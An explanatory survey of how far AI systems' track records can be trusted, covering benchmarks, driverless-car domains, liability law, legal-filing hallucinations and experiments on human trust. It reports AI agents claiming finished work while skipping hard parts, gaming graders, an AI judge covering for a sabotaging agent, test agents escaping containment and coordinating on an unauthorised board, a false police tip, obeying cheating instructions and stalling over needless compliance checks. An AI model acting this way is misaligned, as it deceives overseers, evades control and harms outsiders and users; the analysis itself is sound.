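A user can catch many occasional errors by asking several times and comparing the answers, but this doesn't catch errors that the model repeats every time. Testing one version of a question doesn't reliably reveal these errors either. Among the top 12 models, most of the question families with any failures had them on only one version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although the other three versions led to almost no failures.

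The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these scores are not error rates for everyday use. They also don't show that people are more consistent than models. Human volunteers answered one version from each family once and got 90.8 per cent right. If their mistakes were independent, they would get all four versions right about 68 per cent of the time, with one try at each. By that standard the best models may already be more consistent than people, though nobody has given people the same repeated test.

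### Whole projects and different jobs

Exam questions are short and self-contained, while paid work often takes days and involves many files. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already finished, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the professionals more than 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, when models already did very well on exams of expert knowledge, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects.

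Thirteen months later, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A business still relying on the 2025 result would badly underestimate what agents can do, but even the best agent would produce unacceptable work on more than half of such projects.

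Even this benchmark differs from real freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with other people, and the professionals who supplied the briefs had already finished the job, so the briefs were known to be sufficient. Real clients may forget to mention things, which would make an agent do worse. But they can also send work back to be fixed, and some of the rejected projects might have needed only a small correction.

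EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often coding agents completed tasks from its own researchers without human help. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded an estimated 79 per cent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time when they wrote code for running models and serving them to users. Someone who had relied on an agent for months to monitor training runs, with excellent results, would still know little about its chances of writing serving code successfully.

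Success also depended on how much work the task involved. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents between March and October. If they learned what the agents were good at and stopped assigning other tasks, the success rate would rise without any gain in ability, as it did for the doctor who declined unusual scans. If they grew more ambitious and assigned harder work, the figures would understate the improvement. The same problem affects any record of real use in which users choose the tasks.

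### Work that is hard to check

Users can tell that something is wrong when a program crashes, but a literature review that skips half of the relevant papers may look as good as a thorough one. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 often left out the harder parts of a large task and then said it had finished. It would list everything it had done and barely mention the gaps, if at all. Opus 4.6 was better but had the same fault. Both models did this mostly on long or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check.

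The essay attributes the problem mainly to training. Developers reward a model when a grader approves of its work, and if the grader can't tell whether work on a difficult task is complete, the model can get the same reward for work that only looks thorough. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor, who got a bonus only for speed, neglected careful work for a similar reason. This explanation is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it.

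Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped only partly. These reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading account of the work, and were more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for. Runs that cheated could get better reviews than honest ones while achieving less. Asking the model itself worked surprisingly well. When the author asked whether it had followed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not, much as Sonnet admitted its special cases to Ghosh.

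The evidence for this is mostly one researcher's experience with two models that Anthropic has since replaced. Redwood Research also notes that the researcher gave the models unusually hard tasks and let them run alone for a long time, and it expects fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. The researcher saw about a 70 per cent chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought something similar would very likely persist in work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it.

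If the essay is even partly right, hard-to-check work also makes the user's own record of a system's performance unreliable. Suppose a manager has received 50 reports from an agent and found serious gaps in five of them. If she notices such gaps only one time in five, about 25 of the reports probably had them. She will think the agent is right 90 per cent of the time when it is right about half the time. Longer use won't correct the mistake unless she checks some reports much more thoroughly.

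### A hospital alarm and a missile battery

Older automated systems also performed worse in real use than in earlier tests. Hundreds of American hospitals have used a program from the medical records company Epic to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the program on about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the program raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

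Much of the gap may have come from timing. Wong and colleagues counted only the warnings that came before sepsis began. When they also counted scores from the three hours after it began, the AUROC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. By then a patient's record may already contain signs that doctors suspect sepsis. Epic's figure could therefore have been a fair measure of how well the program identifies patients who have sepsis, but hospitals needed to know whether it could detect cases that their doctors hadn't already noticed.

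The Patriot is an American air defence system that can identify and attack targets automatically under human supervision. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot system failed to engage an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. The US General Accounting Office traced the failure to a small timekeeping error that grew for as long as the computer stayed on. The designers had not expected a Patriot system to run continuously for long periods, and this one had been running for more than 100 hours. Its clock was wrong by about a third of a second, in which time the missile travelled more than half a kilometre.

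According to *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), when the Patriot missile system returned to Iraq in 2003, it hit all nine ballistic missiles it engaged but also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Before the war, the army had tested how the system handled aircraft with a few live interceptions, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions, many with features that the tests had not included.

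A battery that fired at everything would also have hit nine missiles out of nine, so that record is no evidence that the system could recognise a friendly aircraft. The aircraft tests were more relevant but far too small. If the system mistakenly shot down two of 20,000 friendly flights, the error rate was 1 in 10,000, and 300 simulated flights would have had about a 3 per cent chance of revealing even one such error. That assumes the simulated flights resembled the real ones, and many did not.

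The operators were supposed to catch mistakes like these. According to Razin and Alexander, they had the time and the means to stop each attack, but they had been trained to trust the system and not to question it when it reported something strange. Anyone relying on human supervision as a safeguard would have needed to test the operators as well.

### Saying where a system may be used

Makers of driverless cars specify an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. This formally limits what the system's record is taken to prove. SAE International, the engineering body that defined the term, includes restrictions on geography, weather, time of day, and the kind of road and traffic. For example, a company might permit its cars to drive on city streets below a certain speed, within a mapped area, except in snow. If a fully driverless car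 reaches the edge of its domain or the weather becomes unsuitable, it has to stop safely without relying on a person to take over.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis under such limits. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared the taxis' crash rates over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. They found that the taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

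The figure for serious injuries rests on very few Waymo crashes, and the distance was too short to compare deaths. American drivers have a little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a company would need to drive well over 200 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars do better. The evidence on ordinary injuries is strong, and it has support from the insurer Swiss Re, an outside party with money at stake. A study with Swiss Re found 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than expected for human drivers.

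The comparison covered ordinary streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, so it could not show how the cars would do on motorways, and Waymo did not rely on it for that. The company began sending cars onto Phoenix motorways with only employees as passengers in January 2024, and did not offer motorway trips to the public until November 2025. It enters new cities in similar stages. People first drive the cars to map the streets, then the software drives with a specialist in the driver's seat, then employees ride with nobody in that seat, and finally the public rides.

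Limiting self-driving cars to a domain, the set of conditions they are designed to handle, doesn't prevent every failure. In late 2025, school officials in Austin reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and the company recalled its software to fix the fault. Residential streets in daylight were well within the cars' domain. The people who define a domain can miss a dangerous situation because it is too rare or too local.

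A domain of this kind is harder to define for a language model. A car can compare its position with a map, but a language model will usually answer a question even if it is unlike any in its tests. The organisation using the model can still record which tasks it has tested, who the users were, which tools and settings the model had, and who checked the results. For a medical assistant, the domain might be common complaints that a trained nurse has described on a standard form. Patients typing their own symptoms would be outside that domain until someone had tested that use too.

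### When tests understate ability

Some tests make a system look worse because the testers don't set it up as a user would. Most recent models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 35.3 per cent of families at low effort and 67.6 per cent at its highest setting, while Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well at both settings. A company that tested Sonnet only at low effort might reject a model that would have served it well. Another company could just as easily choose Sonnet for its score at high effort and then run it at low effort to save money.

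OpenAI reports a similar effect on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. GPT-5.6 scored higher after testers changed two settings without changing the model, one that let it keep its earlier reasoning and another that condensed the history of a long session. Developers often make such changes in their products, so a benchmark score without them can understate how well the model performs for users.

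Scoring rules can also hide differences that matter to users. Kelly and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a failure, which was reasonable because the questions were harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6 per cent of runs. Counting its refusals and other missing answers as correct would have raised its consistency score from 63.0 to 67.4 per cent. A refusal is annoying, but the user can see it and ask someone else, whereas a wrong answer can look just like a right one. A user who fears undetected errors therefore has reason to want refusals and wrong answers reported separately.

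Old scores also become too low as developers replace their models. The jump on the Remote Labor Index took just over a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. An organisation that tested a model last year has learned little about this year's model, whether the test went well or badly.

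### Trials before wider use

Bean and colleagues recommend testing medical systems with a varied group of real users before offering them to the public, and moving to more realistic conditions only once the systems succeed in made-up scenarios. Hospitals can similarly test an alarm like Epic's by running it silently for a few months. Staff don't see the warnings, so a wrong one puts no patient at risk, and the hospital can later compare the warnings with what happened to the patients.

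Even small trials of this kind can find large problems. The imaginary clinic with many unusual scans could have tried its diagnostic system on 100 of its own scans first. It would have seen about 21 errors instead of the expected 6, a difference far too big to be chance. A trial of this size can't detect an error that happens once in 10,000 cases, like the Patriot's. If one such error could kill someone, a successful trial justifies only a somewhat wider trial, with a person still able to intervene, rather than full release.

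The people in the trial should be the ones who will use the system later, working at their usual speed. If the developer's engineers sit beside them and correct their questions, the trial will measure performance with help that users won't have later. Similarly, a trial in which a specialist checks every answer can measure how often the system makes mistakes, but not how often ordinary users would notice them.

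A good record is also more likely to carry over if someone finds out about failures after the trial ends. People notice when a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, and American regulators require companies to report serious crashes involving driverless cars. A missed case of sepsis is much harder to notice, because doctors may diagnose it themselves a few hours later without anyone asking why the program didn't warn them. Unless the hospital compares its final diagnoses with the program's warnings, it could use the program for years without learning how many cases the program misses.

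## Incidents and legal cases: who answers for an AI system

When an AI system's failure comes to light, such as a missed case of sepsis, it is always a person or an organisation that has to explain it, pay for it or put it right. DeBardeleben thinks this leaves a gap that neither better models nor stricter courts can close alone.

### Where the consequences fall

A computational scientist who hides a failed check to make a simulation look successful can face consequences. If an AI agent does the same, engineers investigate and the laboratory or the vendor bears the consequences, but the component that chose the act had nothing at stake. DeBardeleben calls this *accountability asymmetry*. It doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or on whether people behave better than machines. Better foresight wouldn't remove it either. An agent might correctly predict that loosening a tolerance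 will hide a fault, and loosen it anyway because its deployment rewards finished runs.

DeBardeleben separates four things that people often treat as solutions to the same problem. The table applies them to the simulation agent.

| Mechanism | Acts on | In the simulation example | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model's behaviour | Training makes the agent less likely to hide the fault | Gives the agent no stake in the result |
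| Accountability | A human actor | A scientist knows that hiding the fault could end a career | Doesn't transfer to a system without a career |
| Liability | The vendor or the organisation using the system | The laboratory has a reason to prevent bad results, and pays for them | Reaches the agent only through the organisation's choices |
| Structural trust | The working arrangements | The agent can propose a looser tolerance, but something else must approve it | Doesn't make the agent responsible |

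*Structural trust* is an odd name because it refers to a set of controls, not to anyone's attitude. The controls limit what a system can do alone and keep its actions visible and reversible. They are useful whether we say that people trust the system or only rely on it.

One of DeBardeleben's examples shows why a good alignment result may not settle how much freedom a system should have. When Anthropic launched its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported little misaligned behaviour but still restricted access to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, because of what the model could do in a cyberattack. A very small chance of misconduct that is acceptable in a system that summarises logs can be unacceptable in one that can break into networks.

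### Is it enough to hold firms liable?

Regulators certify autopilots, investigators study their failures, and manufacturers and airlines answer for the harm. Nobody expects fear of personal consequences to keep an autopilot safe. The same arrangements may be enough for AI agents.

DeBardeleben accepts much of this objection and does not want to make the model a legal person. But DeBardeleben replies that liability usually arises after the harm, so it doesn't explain what stops an agent from taking a bad shortcut. The firm has to turn its legal risk into controls that operate before the agent acts. These controls may be light for a system that only reads files, but they must be much stronger for an agent that can change a simulation and submit it.

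This reply understates the effect of liability. In the garage model, the owner fits good brake pads because he expects a penalty if he doesn't, and a firm that expects lawsuits has the same kind of reason to install controls early. Autopilots also show that a component can be very safe without having anything to lose. So the asymmetry doesn't prove that AI agents need a stake of their own.

DeBardeleben is right, though, that an employer loses a safeguard when it replaces a person with an agent. If a scientist is dishonest, the scientist and the firm both face liability. The scientist therefore has a personal reason to avoid misconduct, and knows what happens in the laboratory. With an agent, only the firm has a reason to be careful, and its managers may not know which shortcuts the agent could take. Engineers can test an autopilot thoroughly because its job is narrow, but a general-purpose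 agent may find shortcuts that nobody listed.

As a substitute, DeBardeleben proposes *engineered heterogeneity*, meaning that the process proposing an action should not be the only one to approve or audit it. One component might draft a change to the simulation, a second review it with the diagnostic evidence, and a third carry it out in a test area. An auditor later reviews the whole sequence for checks that have gradually weakened or permissions that have widened. Running the same model twice isn't enough. In simulated cases that Anthropic published in July 2026, a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge chose not to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

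### Could AI systems come to care?

Future AI systems might have lasting interests, such as continuing to operate or keeping a good reputation, and then penalties could deter them. DeBardeleben replies that most systems in use have no durable preferences about themselves, and many start each task with no memory of the last. More importantly, DeBardeleben argues, a system that cared about its own survival might resist being shut down or hide its defects to keep its authority. Penalties would then be safe only if people could impose them reliably without giving the system new reasons to evade control.

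The second reply is stronger. Even people hide mistakes when they fear blame, and a system that nobody fully understands could be much harder to catch. The first reply is less secure because a notice about recording made Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheat less in Ghosh's experiment, even though it had nothing to lose.

Accountability involves explaining what one did and answering questions about it, as well as punishment. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) want software agents to explain their actions, answer questions about them, and demand the same of others. An agent could learn a better procedure from such an exchange, or point out that a failure had a cause outside its control.

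An AI agent can already explain itself and answer questions without having a career, provided that its account is true. It may not be, since the AI sellers studied by Yang and colleagues wrote about correcting themselves but kept lying. Cranefield and Oren expect rational agents designed to reason about accountability to avoid the excessive caution that accountability causes in people. Current language models are not that kind of agent. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model that had read a warning about its responsibility repeated compliance checks while a customer's deadline passed.

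For now, then, people and firms have to answer for AI systems, and the legal cases show how this works.

### A chatbot's promise

The Canadian Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a refund. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

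Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages for the difference between the fares, plus interest and fees.

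Rivers found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He did not hold the company to the chatbot's statement as if it were a contract, so a company that had tested its chatbot well might have had a better defence. The case may not have concerned AI in the modern sense. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves this unclear.

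The case is better evidence about who is responsible than about whether such rulings deter companies from misleading customers. Suppose that one misled customer in 20 pursues a claim to a ruling like this one. The airline's expected cost is then about $41 for each customer it misleads, while it keeps about $651 from each of the other 19. Bad publicity may worry a large company more than the award does. The airline also took the first step towards fixing the chatbot a year before the ruling. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

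### Delegating the dishonesty

Air Canada tried to distance itself from its chatbot after the mistake. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found across 13 experiments that distance can also change what people ask a machine to do.

In the first main study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. The true total was 35, so someone who reported ten sixes gained 25 cents by lying. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups had to delegate the reports to a simple program, and each group instructed it in a different way. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were almost the same.

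| How people reported | What they had to do | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Report each roll | About 95% |
| Through rules | State which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Through training data | Choose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without spelling out the lie. In the garage model's terms, delegation seems to have lowered *m*, people's dislike of cheating.

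The last figure exaggerates the difference. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have counted as honest 14 per cent of the time. The main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead, so the dial's design probably does not explain the whole effect.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. In the die-roll task, they found no evidence that people asked AI agents to cheat more than human agents. In a second task, where agents declared earnings subject to a 35 per cent tax for the Red Cross, the difference was small. On average, people wanted AI agents to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent.

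The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although they earned more by obeying. The AI agents carried out about 95 per cent of them in the die-roll task and about 60 per cent in the tax task. A company that replaces its clerks with software may therefore unknowingly lose a check on cheating, because some of the clerks would have refused such instructions.

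The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. A general reminder about honesty had little effect on most of the four. The most effective message came at the end of the user's instructions and forbade misreporting the die rolls under any circumstances. Ghosh similarly found that a ban on one specific trick worked best.

When someone delegates a task, the law can partly make up for their distance from the work by holding them responsible for the result, however vague their instructions were. Courts already hold lawyers responsible in this way for work they delegate.

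### Invented citations

In 2023, two lawyers in New York filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* containing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. According to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers stood by the cases when the court and their opponents questioned them, and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after being questioned. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

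By November 2026, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had identified 2,334 decisions involving material invented by AI (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involved people representing themselves, but more than 800 involved licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

These cases are a fairly clean test of sanctions, because the lawyers almost always had the skill to avoid the error. Any lawyer can check whether a cited case exists, and free tools do it in seconds. Lawyers also sign what they file and can lose their licence. Yet Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 14 American cases involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The famous fine in 2023 evidently did not stop the practice, but it may have slowed it, since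 lawyers' use of AI has grown greatly since 2023 and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no invented cases.

The penalties are often mild. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. When courts ordered payment, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. These sums may include the other side's costs. Several courts wrote that they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the problem sooner. This gives lawyers a reason to admit an error once someone finds it, but perhaps less reason to check beforehand.

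Courts also try to match the penalty to what each person did. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. In another case, which Brinsa describes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself, but his firm was not sanctioned. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and the lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee. When told that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases.

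Sparing a careful firm gives other firms a reason to adopt policies, which is how DeBardeleben thinks liability should work. But a policy and a training course are easy for a court to verify, like O'Neill's indicators, and this lawyer evidently didn't read the cases he cited even though his firm had both.

Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and had found 117 so far in the fourth when Robert's article appeared. Some of the fall is probably due to a delay in finding decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of those must have come from earlier quarters. Charlotin attributes any real fall largely to better AI tools. Lawyers are unlikely to have used AI less, because they were still adopting it. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96 per cent of law firms' summer trainees used AI at work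 in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

If Charlotin is right, the improvement came more from better tools than from fear among their users. But the companies that sell the tools had customers to lose, so accountability may have worked through them instead. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. That rule addresses the easiest error to find. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily for the client, or relied on real decisions that a higher court had set aside. A judge may never notice such mistakes, and neither may the client they harm.

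### Accidents during testing

The lawyers had read, or could have read, what they filed. But in 2026, several AI agents took actions that affected outsiders while their developers were testing them, and nobody had approved those specific actions.

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Associated Press, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*), and one of those pages was a police site with a form for submitting information. The site marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. Anthropic did not tell the police until 7 October (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), and the police called the delay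 unacceptable.

A person who sent a false tip might have to answer to the police, but in this case Anthropic answered for the model by publishing a report in October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In it, Anthropic also announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This structural control would stop a repeat even if the model had learned nothing. However, it also removes a condition that the model will meet in real use, so the tests may now reveal less about how the model behaves online.

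The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was much more serious. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, they got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. DeBardeleben writes that the company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No person directed each step, but OpenAI had told the agents to pursue advanced attacks, had made them less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben therefore objects to saying the models had "gone rogue". As far as we know, they were still pursuing the goal of the test.

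In August, the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The report supports DeBardeleben's view that the goal of the test drove the agents, but it complicates the remedy. If hundreds of agents can coordinate against their instructions, a company should not count one agent as an independent check on another just because they run separately.

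California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). No court has ruled yet. The claim is about the company's choices before the test, so the state does not have to prove what the agents' goals were. If the state wins, other developers will have a clearer reason to secure their tests. But OpenAI already had reason to fear lawsuits and bad publicity before July, and its containment still failed.

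Anthropic had similar accidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access. Claude may therefore have mistaken real computers for part of the exercise, and if so, better motives would have done little to prevent the accidents.

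Anthropic said that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in line with a culture of blameless reviews. Such reviews look for causes without punishing individuals, so that staff will admit mistakes. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked for a detailed account, including any negligence by Anthropic, and called for hearings and federal rules. The two approaches can work together if employees can speak freely while the company still pays for the harm. But a company that expects a lawsuit may discourage its staff from writing down what went wrong.

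Government testing before release would not necessarily have prevented these accidents. NPR's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) mentions a June executive order that asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models before public release. The agents broke into outside systems earlier, during the companies' own tests.

### Europe's new product rules

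Moffatt had to show that Air Canada was careless. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, an injured person can succeed by proving that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, without having to prove carelessness. The directive explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. It was uncertain whether the old rules, from 1985, covered software. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

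The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. They address two features of AI that would otherwise make claims difficult. First, a system can change after its sale, so the manufacturer stays responsible for defects caused by updates or continued learning while these remain under its control. Second, a patient can hardly find out why a diagnostic program failed, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

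The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. It would not have helped Moffatt, whose only loss was overpaying for a ticket. It also wouldn't help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim. In most countries a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence may matter a lot for AI models, because even their makers often can't predict their behaviour.

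A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 to make it easier to sue when someone's fault led an AI system to cause harm, including harm that product law leaves out, such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims of such harm still depend on each country's ordinary law, where they usually have to prove both the fault and that it caused the harm.

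### What nobody counts

Charlotin's database includes only cases in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI, so it omits fake citations that nobody caught. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered, but the number that courts missed is unknown. The British tracker described in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases in October, but it mixes suspected cases with confirmed ones. Incident reports also miss problems that nobody notices. Axios reported that two of the organisations affected by Anthropic's tests had not noticed anything, so they could not have complained.

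Harm that liability prevented is even harder to see, because it never leads to a court case. Suppose that, without liability, chatbots would mislead 1,000 customers a year in each of two countries. The first country imposes strict liability, so companies fix most of the errors, only 100 customers lose money, and half of them sue. The second has no liability, so all 1,000 lose money and none sue. Someone who counted court cases would find 50 in the first country and none in the second, and might wrongly conclude that chatbots did more harm in the first.

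To measure the effect of liability, researchers need to compare the harm itself under different rules, as Frakes and Gruber did with military patients who could not sue. Laboratory markets make this comparison easy, but liability in them is always enforced. The new European directive may offer a comparison outside the laboratory, since products on the market before 9 December stay under the old rules. The comparison will be imperfect because software companies update their products constantly, and a large enough change can bring an old product under the new rules. Companies have also known the date since 2024, and any that made their products safer in advance would make the directive's effect look smaller than it was.

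## Surveys and experiments on how people decide to trust AI

Liability may make AI products safer, but users still have to decide which tasks to give them. Most people ask a chatbot some questions and guess from its answers what else it can do. Few test it properly before they start using it.

### Guessing from a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 guesses about whether a language model would correctly answer questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law and mathematics. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change what people expected on the other.

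These guesses affect how well a model performs in use, because they determine which questions people ask it. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that never make mistakes in arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who recognises the first model's limits will ask it only for arithmetic and always get the right answer. If she concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics and asks it about the three subjects equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong, so she will do worse with the more capable model.

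To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a small language model on their survey to predict people's expectations, then compared its predictions with the actual answers of eight larger models. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if users relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. It matched them worst if users demanded 99 per cent confidence, as they might for medical advice, because a wrong answer then counts 99 times as much as a right one, and people expected slightly too much of GPT-4 on the questions it got wrong.

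The differences at that strict threshold were tiny. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392. Both scores imply that people would have given the models' wrong answers roughly a 60 per cent chance of being right. All eight models are also long out of date. The study is good evidence that people misjudge language models, but it only weakly supports the claim that they misjudge the most capable ones most.

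People may make these misjudgements partly because they expect AI to find the same things hard as they do. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) asked participants to predict whether ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would solve various school mathematics problems. The version of ChatGPT tested, GPT-3.5, solved 82 per cent of the 414 problems and was no more likely to fail on those that people found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on the hard problems, though difficulty affected these predictions only about half as much as it affected predictions about a person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

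In another experiment, 117 participants repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI system, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both. After 60 rounds, participants chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind. Giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI would solve 14.4 of the 20 on average, while giving them all to the AI would solve 13.2. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 34 per cent of participants gave it all 20 problems, compared with 15 per cent when the researchers presented it as a black box.

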